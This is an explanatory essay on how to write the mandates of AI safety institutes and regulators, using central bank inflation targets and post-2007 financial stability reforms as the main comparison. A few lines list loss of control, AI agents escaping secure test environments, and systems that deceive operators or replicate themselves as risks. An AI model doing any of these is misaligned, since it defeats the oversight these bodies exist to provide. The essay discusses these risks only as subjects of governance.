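# How to write the mandate of an AI safety institute or regulator when the risks keep changing

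## What a mandate contains and why its width matters

Most governments that want to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have begun by creating a public body to study or regulate it. Each body needs a mandate, which is the objectives, scope, functions and powers that a statute or government decision gives it. Mandates are hard to write because a legislature has to set the body's duties now, while much of the body's work will concern risks that nobody can yet list.

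Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 show that the list of risks is unsettled. On October 7 Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework for federal AI standards. Its catastrophic risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaping from secure test environments, according to *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* from MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Five weeks later two members of the House introduced the American AI Security Act. Its reviews would check for serious cyber capabilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In these accounts, the House bill adds radiological weapons but doesn't mention escaping agents.

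A drafter can respond to this uncertainty with a narrow mandate, which sets one or a few objectives, or a closed list of risks, firms or tools. This makes the body predictable and easy to hold to account, but may leave it without authority when a new risk appears. A wide mandate is more likely to cover new risks, but it makes the body less predictable and harder to hold to account.

### The five parts of a mandate

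It helps to take a mandate apart before asking how wide it should be.

- The objective is the purpose of the body. Britain's institute began with the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", in the words of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).
- The perimeter is the set of firms, products or activities over which the body has authority. The European Union's AI Act draws its perimeter mainly around AI models and AI systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.
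- The functions are the tasks that the body carries out itself, such as testing whether a new model could help someone mount a cyberattack.
- The powers are what the body can make others do. The EU's AI Office can request information from companies that provide models and can apply sanctions, as Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, note.
- The procedure for change determines who may alter the other four parts, and how. South Korea's AI law lists areas of use that have a high impact on people, and the last item on the list lets a presidential decree add more, as the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* shows (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University).

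An authority's functions are easily confused with its powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws and policies, needed a rule to distinguish them. A clause that gives an authority "the following powers" does not by itself count as governance of a risk, because it gives the authority a capacity but no task. A duty to "analyse systemic risks and unforeseen risks emerging from GPAI [general-purpose AI] models" does count. That duty also covers unforeseen risks without having to list them.

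A body can also have a task without the power to perform it. Britain's institute started with very broad evaluation priorities, including chemical weapons, psychological harm, effects on democracy and loss of control, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected them to expand. But the institute could not require any company to hand over a model.

The American AI Security Act takes roughly the reverse approach, with strong powers over a short list of risks. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Release would then generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of October 2026, offers a third combination. It defines AI businesses to include nearly anyone who develops, sells or licenses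 AI systems, as well as suppliers of substantial computing infrastructure, but according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would produce only voluntary standards.

So "narrow" and "wide" mean little until one says which part of the mandate they describe. Drafters who grant strong powers also tend to write a shorter list of subjects, for a reason given in *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how to design AI governance institutions. An investigator with a broad scope may have to justify each action before taking it, whereas a narrow scope makes it clearer what the investigator may look into.

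### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute tests models, does research and advises, while a regulator sets and enforces rules. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate but no regulatory powers or general responsibility for AI. The British institute's founding paper also ruled out certifying any system as safe or taking responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Kim Myuhng-joo, the first head of South Korea's institute, said at its opening that it would help local firms reduce risks to their competitiveness "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, 2024).

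The EU's AI Office does both jobs. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that the Office had the broadest scope of the bodies it compared and was the only one with regulatory powers.

The difference is clearest in how a body gets access to a model. An institute needs the consent of the developer, and sometimes of the developer's government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says access returned after 17 days. However, ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

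A regulator can demand what an institute can only request, but companies may be more guarded with a body that can punish them. The Centre for Future Generations raises this as a possible drawback of the AI Office's double role but gives no example. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in both arrangements. They think an institute can work with industry more easily if other agencies handle regulation, but also that rules might be technically sounder if the experts and the enforcers belonged to the same organization.

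### Creation by ministers or by statute

A minister can create a body by announcing it. Britain's prime minister created the AI Security Institute, which took its current name in February 2025, this way on October 26, 2023. The document setting out its functions and scope followed one week later, according to the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). In July 2026 a later prime minister used the same kind of decision to move the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Its mission has also changed, and it now aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

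The alternative is to establish the body and its functions by statute, so that a minister alone cannot change them. Governments often announce a body first and legislate later. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, before its AI Basic Act provided for one (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the existing federal AI standards centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

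The ministerial route is quick, but a government that can add a task in a week can also remove one in a week. Ministers can rewrite an objective or a list of functions, but they cannot give a body the right to demand a company's model simply by announcing it. In Britain that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A body without a statute can therefore have a very flexible objective but no powers. A statute can grant those powers, but its wording is then hard to change unless the legislature has also delegated a way to update it.

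### The case for a narrow mandate

The oldest argument for a narrow mandate concerns commitment. Suppose an institute must promote both safety and national competitiveness, and its tests show that a domestic model gives real help with a pathogen, a few days before a launch that ministers are keen on. The institute could cite safety to justify a public warning or competitiveness to justify silence. Companies and foreign governments know this beforehand, so they discount the institute's promises. An institute whose only objective is safety has less room to back down, so its promises are more credible, meaning that others believe it will follow its mandate even when it is tempted not to. Economists have modelled this argument formally for central banks and inflation.

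A single goal also makes a body's performance easier to measure. A parliamentary committee can ask whether the body met that goal, whereas a body with five goals can usually point to one that went well. But having a single goal doesn't guarantee that it can be measured. Inflation is a published number, but nobody has a way to measure progress on a goal such as "minimise surprise".

A mandate's width also affects democratic control. The broader the wording, the more an unelected official decides whose business to restrict and why, a choice that many people think belongs to elected legislators. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) points out that detailed, consistent rules also let firms predict enforcement and protect them from arbitrary demands.

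Advocates of narrow mandates also worry about capture, where an industry comes to steer the body that oversees it, and about drift, where a body's work moves away from its founders' purpose. Extra objectives such as growth or innovation give lobbyists something to appeal to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the British institute as an example of drift, because its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security, and its change of name took civil society's concerns out of scope. The example is fair, but the institute also had no statute, which may explain the shift just as well as its broad mission does. A narrow mandate also does not remove a body's dependence on industry. Critics have already raised concerns about capture at the first institutes, which had a narrow focus, because they relied on friendly relations with the companies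 whose models they tested.

A more practical argument for a narrow mandate is that it may make hiring easier. Araujo and colleagues say the first institutes were useful partly because they were small, expert and free of duties that bring heavy procedure. The Centre for Future Generations found that the American institute had a head of AI safety 74 days into its setup, while the EU's AI Office, which has a much wider brief, still had no head for its AI safety unit after 104 days. This is weak evidence about the effect of width, because the AI Office also grew out of an existing administration, which could have slowed hiring whatever its mandate contained.

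### The case for a wide mandate

A closed list works only if the people who write it can foresee what it will need to cover. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based AI regulation, which sorts systems by level of risk and scales the rules to match, assumes that someone can list the risks in advance and that their causes will stay the same. Neither assumption is safe when people keep putting AI systems to new uses.

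AI agents illustrate the difficulty, because how dangerous an agent is depends on where it runs, which tools it can reach and what permissions it has. If a company connects last year's model to its payment system, the risk rises but the model stays the same, so rules that attach to the model may not tighten. *Regulating AI Agents* finds this weakness in the EU's AI Act, where higher risks do not bring stricter obligations. Broader wording can cover risks that emerge later. The British paper of 2023 listed "loss of control" among its evaluation priorities and mentioned systems that deceive their operators or replicate themselves. Agents escaping from test environments, a newer worry in 2026, fit under that heading without amendment.

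Risks also fall between agencies, since each looks first at what its own statute names. Some matters belong to no agency. None of the US federal documents examined in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* mentions the welfare and rights of AI systems, although the study's own list of risks includes them. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a domestic industry of independent AI testers. They concede that this lies beyond its remit as a security research body and would take a deliberate political decision, but they see no public body better placed to do it. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Araujo and colleagues would rather leave most AI policy to a range of agencies and keep the institute focused on advanced models.

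A narrow mandate is harmful mainly because legislatures often cannot amend it quickly. US senators left for their pre-election recess in the autumn of 2026 without advancing a comprehensive AI package. After the November elections, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Britain's government found a faster route in October, when it announced that it would add loss-of-control risks to a pending cyber security bill (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*), but this route is available only when a suitable bill is already pending.

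Stix argues that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that when something changes unexpectedly, governments tend to use the bodies and legal texts they already have because that is faster than building new ones. A mandate's original wording may therefore determine what a government can do in the first weeks of a crisis. This favours a wide mandate, but only up to a point, because Stix also expects a body that coordinates others to do its job less well the more it takes on.

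Over-specific rules may lock in the wrong remedy, and over-flexible ones invite loopholes and manipulation. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to start by gathering information but stay able to move quickly to active steering once they know more. Drafters can provide for this with devices such as a catch-all clause (a final item in a list of duties that allows other action needed for the body's purpose) and a delegated update power (authority to change a law's definitions, lists or thresholds without passing a new law). A body's record is a better guide than principle to whether such devices work under pressure. The relevant parts of that record are what the mandate fixed, what it left open, who could widen it, and what happened when a new risk came.

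## How a narrow inflation target made central banks credible

Central banks are the best-documented case of legislatures deliberately giving public bodies a narrow goal. In the 1970s inflation passed 20% in Britain and Japan, and in 1992 it was still above 40% in 45 countries. By 2019 the International Monetary Fund was forecasting 1.6% for the advanced economies. Cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, attributes most of the decline to governments handing monetary policy to independent central banks. The theory behind that reform began as an attempt to explain why competent, well-meaning governments kept producing inflation that nobody wanted.

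### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained the puzzle with houses on a flood plain. In their example, society is better off if nobody builds there, but once houses are standing, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but buyers don't believe this because they know a reasonable government will build them once families live on the plain. So the houses go up, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the spending on flood protection.

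Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The government will later not want to carry out the plan that is best today, and people who foresee this respond to what it will do, whatever it has promised. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, the public makes a decision in the first period that depends on the policy it expects in the second. By the second period that decision has been made, so a policymaker who picks the best available action ignores how the public's expectation of that action affected it. Kydland and Prescott stress that such a policymaker is neither stupid nor short-sighted. The problem arises because there is no way to bind whoever holds the post later.

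Inflation has the same structure. Firms and unions set wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour is cheaper than planned and employment rises for a while. A government that has convinced everyone it will keep prices stable can therefore create some jobs with a little surprise inflation. But wage-setters know this and build the extra inflation into their contracts.

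In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) worked out where the process stops. Expected inflation rises until the government judges that the harm from one more point of inflation would equal the benefit of the extra jobs. The public then anticipates inflation correctly, so unemployment is the same as it would have been with stable prices, but inflation is higher. The government in their model shares the public's preferences, so this happens even without bad politicians. The result depends on the government wanting unemployment below its natural rate, which Barro and Gordon justify by pointing to taxes and benefits that discourage work.

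In the months before the May 1997 British election, for example, the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, repeatedly rejected the Bank of England's advice to raise interest rates, according to *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025), by two of the Bank's staff, Salib and Ghazaleh. Clarke may have had sound economic reasons. But wanting to win the election would have led him to the same decision, so wage-setters and lenders could not tell what his motive was.

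Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule that was simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker broke it, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary rules that took effect only after two years. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon considered reputation as a substitute for such a rule. If the public expects low inflation until the government fails to deliver it, and high inflation afterwards, the government has a reason to keep inflation low. They found that the outcome lies between pure discretion and the ideal rule, and is closer to discretion when the policymaker cares little about the future, as a minister facing an election may.

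### What a strict target costs

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can gain by appointing a "conservative" central banker, who cares more about inflation relative to jobs than society does. The public expects less inflation under such a banker, which lowers actual inflation. But this banker does too little for employment when a large shock hits the economy.

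A short model shows the trade-off. Let x be output relative to its normal level, p inflation, pᵉ the inflation people expected when they set wages, and u a shock that averages zero and has variance V:

x = p − pᵉ + u

Society dislikes inflation, and it also dislikes output that differs from a goal k, which is above normal. Its loss is

p² + a(x − k)²

where a is the weight it puts on output. The size of k measures the temptation, since with k at zero nobody would gain from surprise inflation.

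Now let a bank decide, and suppose it acts as if the weight on output were b instead of a. It sees the shock, takes expected inflation as given, and chooses p to minimise p² + b(x − k)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = b(pᵉ + k − u)/(1 + b)

The public knows how the bank behaves. Because the shock averages zero, expected inflation has to satisfy pᵉ = b(pᵉ + k)/(1 + b), which means pᵉ = bk. Average inflation is therefore bk, and output differs from normal only by u/(1 + b). Putting both results into society's loss and averaging over the shocks gives

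b²k² + V(b² + a)/(1 + b)² + ak²

The first term is the cost of temptation, and it disappears if the bank puts no weight on output. The second is the cost of shocks, which is lowest when b equals a, so that the bank shares society's priorities. Monetary policy cannot reduce the third. A mandate with a single inflation goal, obeyed to the letter, corresponds to b = 0. With a = 1 and k = 2, the losses are:

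| Bank's weight on output (b) | Average inflation | Loss with small shocks (V = 1) | Loss with large shocks (V = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| 0 (strict single target) | 0 | 5.0 | 20 |

The strict target is the best of the three when shocks are small but the worst when they are large, because the bank holds inflation at zero while output absorbs every shock in full. In general, the strict target beats a bank with society's own weight only if V is less than (1 + a)k², which is 8 in this example. The case for a single goal therefore depends on how strong the temptation is relative to the size of the surprises.

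Rogoff showed in general that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. In the example, the best b is about 0.14 when shocks are small and about 0.53 when they are large. Even when shocks are small, leaving a little room for the second goal helps slightly, reducing the loss from 5.0 to 4.9.

In theory, a rule could keep average inflation at zero and still let the bank respond to each shock exactly as society would wish. The losses would be 4.5 and 12, lower than anything in the table. But outsiders would have to see the shocks too, because otherwise a bank that gave in to temptation could blame a shock that never happened. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. Its solution is a legal cap on inflation that leaves the bank free to choose any rate below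 it. The cap should be tighter when temptation is strong and the bank's private knowledge matters little.

Other economists proposed escape clauses, which let a central bank set its rule aside when a shock exceeds a stated size. In 2021, Rogoff thought that central banks had been too slow to use one in 2008 and that this had made the recession deeper and longer. He also recalled Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make demand for money unstable, and a central bank bound by his rule would have had to keep following it.

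Journal referees had a different objection to Rogoff's 1985 paper. They thought a government could take away a central bank's independence whenever it liked. Rogoff answered that doing so involves friction, which may be enough to protect the bank. The wording of the statute therefore matters, because it determines how difficult it is for a government to remove that independence.

### The Bank of England Act as a drafting model

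Britain took a long time to accept the argument. The Treasury considered an independent Bank of England four times between 1988 and 1993, but Margaret Thatcher, prime minister at the start of that period, thought the change would look like an abdication by her chancellor. Gordon Brown announced the Bank's independence on May 6, 1997, days after Labour won the election. According to the Bank's summary of the reform, a new Monetary Policy Committee took its first decision on interest rates within a month. The *Bank of England Act 1998* did not come into force until June 1998. Until then, the arrangement rested on a letter from a minister, much as Britain's AI institute rests on a ministerial decision today.

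The Bank was wary of a statutory objective. For three centuries its legislation had left its purpose almost entirely undefined, and its officials liked the freedom. The governor, Eddie George, told the directors that month that the Bank should not define its objectives so tightly that it couldn't do things it hadn't thought of before. The Act that followed was tightly worded in one place but left room for interpretation in several others.

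The ranking of goals is the tight part of the mandate. The Bank's first objective is "to maintain price stability", and its second is "subject to that, to support the economic policy of Her Majesty's Government", including growth and employment. A secondary objective is one that a body may pursue only as far as its primary objective allows. In the model's terms, the words "subject to that" correspond to a b that is small but not zero. Brown said he had wanted the same objectives as the US Federal Reserve, whose two goals have equal rank, but his wording was much closer to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which followed the German central bank law of 1957.

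The Act requires the Treasury to define price stability in writing at least once a year, publish the definition and lay it before Parliament. The chancellor does this in a remit letter, a published instruction that details a body's objectives within limits set by statute. The November 2024 letter, *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024), confirmed a target of 2% a year on the consumer prices index. Until 2003 the target was 2.5% on a retail price index, and the chancellor changed it without amending the Act. The drafters had kept the number out of the Act partly because Britain might later have joined a fixed exchange rate. A bank with a legal duty to hit an inflation figure might then have been barred from defending the currency.

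The Act also leaves the choice of tools open. It does not define "monetary policy" or list the Bank's instruments. During the debates, the Conservative opposition warned that judges might end up deciding what the term covered. The minister replied that a precise definition wasn't possible and that the legislation had to be able to respond to change. The Bank later bought government bonds on a very large scale without new legislation, though Brown's 1997 letter had not mentioned this tool. The Act sets no deadline for bringing inflation back to target, which lets the chancellor advise on speed, and from 2011 the remit letters put more emphasis on the medium term.

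The Bank may demand information from listed kinds of financial business, and the Treasury can amend that list by order after consulting the Bank and those affected. An AI regulator would need a similar delegated power if new kinds of developer appeared.

So much ministerial discretion could undo the commitment. A House of Lords committee concluded in 1999 that a remit letter must be a valid interpretation of the Act. A chancellor could not call inflation in the high single figures "price stability", and downgrading the goal would require amending the Act. Changes that the Act allows face weaker safeguards. Parliament does not vote on remit letters, and the Bank has no formal right to comment on a draft. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, recalled that some colleagues worried about "subtle backseat driving" in 2013, when a new remit nudged the Monetary Policy Committee towards giving guidance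 on future interest rates. In 2023 another Lords committee asked the government to publish drafts. The government refused, saying that this could create long periods of uncertainty.

The secondary objective has grown in the same way. Chancellors have used their letters to add energy security and climate goals to the economic policy that the Bank must support. How far this obliges the Bank to act is open to dispute. Bank Underground's *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025) sets out a narrower reading, in which the Bank supports government policy where it can in the course of keeping prices stable. A wider reading would also let it support that policy by other means.

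Several duties make it easier to see whether the Bank has kept its promise. The committee announces each decision, publishes minutes that record how members voted, and reports regularly on inflation. The best-known duty comes from the remit letter rather than the Act. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the committee will do about it. Bailey (2025) wrote one in September 2025, when inflation was 3.8%, and the Bank of England (2026) sent another in April 2026, when the latest figure was 3.3%. The chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's forecast that energy costs from the Iran war would keep inflation up. Under the remit letters, a miss may be due to a shock and need not mean the policy has failed. But the governor has to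 argue in public that the shock was real, which partly addresses the problem of a bank blaming an imaginary shock.

The Act also lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, give the Bank orders on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the Bank's monetary policy objectives have no legal effect.

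No government has used this power. In 2021 Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the prime minister, told Parliament that officials had talked in March 2020 about emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt. The chancellor denied that he or his officials had attended any such meeting. The governor, Andrew Bailey, said he had heard no such discussion and that suspending price stability would be a catastrophic mistake. The power probably does so little damage to the Bank's credibility because using it would be so visible that governments are reluctant to do so.

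Salib and Ghazaleh consider the framework resilient and credit the remit letters for much of that resilience. They work for the Bank, so they are not neutral judges, but the framework did adapt. Over 25 years the target, the price index, the time horizon and the tools all changed, while the ranking of the two goals stayed the same.

### What the evidence supports

The classic study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. It scored each central bank's independence by averaging two existing indices. Germany and Switzerland had the highest scores and average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain had the lowest scores, and their inflation averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment. Output did not vary more in countries with independent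 banks, although Rogoff's model predicts that it should.

With only 16 countries, though, a third factor could easily explain the pattern. Adam Posen suggested one in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995). He argued that countries whose financial industry dislikes inflation and is strong enough to get its way end up with both independent central banks and low inflation. When he included a measure of this opposition, built from features of each country's banking and political systems, independence no longer explained inflation. If Posen is right, a country that copies the statute but lacks strong opposition to inflation will gain little. George Blunden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had said something similar in 1990, when he described his ideal as an independent bank in a society that already wanted stable money.

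Posen's *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) is even more critical of the theory. If people believe an independent bank's promises, they should moderate their wage demands as soon as it announces lower inflation, and the bank should be able to bring inflation down with less unemployment. Posen looked for this benefit in 17 rich countries and didn't find it. Independent banks may have achieved low inflation because they were willing to cause higher unemployment, rather than because people believed their promises.

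Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron studied a larger sample of 62 countries in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). They tried to explain average inflation from 1973 to 1994 using openness to trade, public debt, political stability, past inflation and central bank independence. Independence explained little once they accounted for the other factors. One possible reason is that the indices of independence are based on what the law says, and in many poorer countries practice departs from the law.

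In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled the results of 59 studies. They found that journals were more likely to print results showing an effect, but after correcting for this publication bias they still found that independence lowers inflation. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited*, published the same year, they let the effect differ between countries in a sample of more than 100 and found no general relationship. The safest reading is that independence helps in some countries, and that the early cross-country charts exaggerated how much.

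Britain in 1997 offers a cleaner test, because the announcement surprised the markets and bond prices reacted at once. The British government sells both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the gap between their yields roughly measures the inflation that investors expect. Mark Spiegel examined this gap in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (1998) and concluded that the announcement had lowered expected inflation by roughly half a percentage point. Using daily bond data, Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson later found in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010) that economic news stopped affecting British investors' expectations of inflation many years ahead after 1997. This is what one would expect if investors trusted the Bank to bring inflation back to target.

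Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, but the chancellor continued to set interest rates until the Bank of England took over in May 1997. The narrow target had not been enough to convince investors while a minister was responsible for meeting it, which suggests that the change in who set rates mattered.

The cross-country studies have a related limitation, because their indices mostly score who appoints a bank's leaders and whether ministers can overrule them, and give much less weight to how many goals the bank has. The Federal Reserve scored near the top of Alesina and Summers' list, and US inflation averaged about 4%, while employment was one of the Fed's legal goals. The evidence for a single goal is therefore thinner than the evidence for independence, which is fairly good.

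### New Zealand's second goal

New Zealand comes closest to a direct test of a narrow mandate, because it changed the number of goals while keeping the central bank independent. From 1989 price stability was the Reserve Bank's only statutory objective for monetary policy, and the bank pioneered inflation targeting. In December 2018 a Labour-led government passed a law that added maximum sustainable employment alongside price stability from April 2019. A new government reversed the change in December 2023, within weeks of taking office.

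In between, inflation had reached 7.3%, against a target range of 1 to 3%. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in Britain and 10.6% in the euro area, where price stability formally comes first, and at 9.1% in the United States, where it shares first place with employment. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine hit all these economies, and the wording of the mandate seems to have made little difference to inflation. The comparison does not support opponents of the second goal, who blamed it for distracting the bank. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, had said in 2012 that banks with one main goal and banks with two had come to behave so similarly that there was little left to argue about. Australia has since moved in the opposite direction to New Zealand and written a dual mandate more clearly into law.

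Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow to change, but a legislature can change a statutory goal as quickly as it can amend the law. New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber, and a government with a majority there can rewrite the central bank's purpose in days.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

The commitment problem also applies to AI. Once hospitals and businesses depend on a model, withdrawing it is expensive, and its developer knows this in advance. The developer is in the same position as someone building on the flood plain, and may not believe a safety body's threat to act later. The central bankers' remedy is much harder to transfer, because it depends on a numerical target.

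Britain's statistics office, which is separate from the Bank of England, publishes inflation every month, and nearly everyone accepts the figure as a fair measure of what the Bank is supposed to control. A miss of more than a percentage point automatically triggers the open letter, so nobody has to decide whether the Bank has done badly enough to owe an explanation. Misses are frequent and survivable, and both the Bank and its critics can learn from them. Bond prices give a rough daily measure of whether investors believe the Bank.

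An AI safety body has none of this. People disagree about which harms its goal should cover, and the worst of those harms are rare, so a year without a catastrophe may be the result of good work or luck. A legislature could pick a substitute, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and order the body to keep it below a limit. But developers can train their models to do well on a known test, and a low score on last year's dangers may be no guide to this year's. No one knows the size of the shocks either, the V in the model, which determines whether a strict single target does better or worse than a looser one.

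## How central banks handled financial crises and climate change

In August 2007 British inflation was 1.8%, and the Bank of England was doing well by the measure in its remit. On September 14 savers began queuing to empty their accounts at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The inflation target gave no warning because inflation doesn't measure the health of lenders. Central banks have since had to deal with two large risks outside their targets, financial instability and climate change. Britain's Parliament wrote a new mandate to cover financial instability, but central banks have mostly dealt with climate change under mandates they already had.

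### A gap between three authorities

When the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1998, it lost the job of supervising banks to a new Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Treasury kept responsibility for the legal framework. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) between the three promised that each would have "unambiguous and well-defined responsibilities".

Northern Rock had grown by borrowing from other financial institutions, and in August 2007 those lenders cut back their lending. The run that followed was the first on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, and it stopped only when the government guaranteed the deposits. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) mainly blamed the bank's directors, but it also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty and that the three authorities had no clear leader. The authorities had not planned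 how to announce the guarantee. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, they had noticed gaps in their ability to deal with a failing institution in 2004 but did not treat closing them as a priority.

The larger failure concerned systemic risk, which is risk to all or a significant part of the financial system. A bank that looks healthy on its own can still be in danger because of its links to others. In 2007 nobody knew which institutions held the losses on American sub-prime mortgages, so lenders stopped trusting one another. Asset prices fell, which damaged banks that had seemed sound. Regulation aimed at systemic risk is called macroprudential regulation. A House of Lords committee concluded that this regulation had failed in Britain and that the memorandum had defined the three authorities' roles inadequately, according to UK Parliament's *Lords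 publish banking supervision and regulation report* (2009).

In *Banking Crisis* (2009), the Treasury Committee explained that the gap had opened because each authority took a minimalist view of its own job, so necessary actions "fell between three stools". Officials later called this "underlap". One speaker in the Commons, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012), said the authorities' joint committee had not met once in a decade.

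The Bank had a narrow target and the FSA had a very wide mandate, running from global investment banks to the smallest high-street financial adviser, but both missed the danger. The UK government's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) partly blames the narrow target, arguing that central banks paid less attention to the whole system as they concentrated on inflation. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, admitted that regulators around the world had concentrated on the details of capital rules and neglected liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it. The Treasury Committee thought one reason was that liquidity is so hard to define. The Treasury's view in 2009 was that judgements mattered more than structure, since no country's arrangements had fully protected it.

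Parliament's first reform, the Banking Act 2009, gave the Bank a statutory objective to help protect financial stability and some powers to deal with failing banks, but no way to restrain banks that looked healthy. The governor, Mervyn King, compared the Bank to a church whose congregation came to weddings and burials but ignored the sermons in between. He asked Parliament either to match the Bank's powers to its responsibility or to accept that the Bank could only publish reports and make speeches.

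The Treasury Committee was also critical. It said that nobody had been formally responsible for financial stability before the crisis and that five bodies now were or soon would be. It wanted an answer to "Who gets fired?" if another crisis came. It also recommended deciding which instruments were needed before choosing who should hold them.

### The Financial Policy Committee

The *Financial Services Act 2012* split the Financial Services Authority's work between two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Act also created a Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England to monitor the financial system as a whole.

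The new committee's objective is broad. It must contribute to the Bank's financial stability objective and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The Act names three sources of systemic risk: the structure of markets, the way risk is spread across the sector, and unsustainable borrowing or credit growth. It introduces them with the words "include, in particular", so the committee can also act on sources the drafters didn't foresee. The risk can arise in Britain or abroad. The one outer limit is that the Act doesn't authorise the committee to do anything that it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term.

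The committee's powers are much narrower. It can direct the two regulators to apply a macroprudential measure to a class of firms, but not to a single named firm, and the regulators must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. The Treasury decides by order which measures count as macroprudential, and both Houses of Parliament must normally approve the order first. In an urgent case the Treasury can make the order at once, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it.

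In March 2012, the UK's interim Financial Policy Committee asked for three tools, according to CLMR's *UK Financial Policy Committee Statement on Macro-Prudential Powers*. A countercyclical capital buffer makes banks hold more capital when credit is growing fast. Sectoral capital requirements do the same for a particular type of lending, and a leverage ratio limits a bank's total exposure relative to its capital. The UK government had planned to keep the list out of the Act because the tools were relatively untested and it expected to adjust them.

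On all other matters, the committee can only make recommendations. For some of these, the two regulators must comply or explain why they haven't. The committee can also recommend that the Treasury bring new activities under regulation. The government had in mind innovations such as shadow banking, which is bank-like lending outside the regulated banks. The Treasury can refuse, but a refusal would be visible because the committee normally has to publish its recommendations within six weeks of the meeting. This lets the experts look for gaps in regulation but leaves elected politicians to decide whether to extend the experts' authority.

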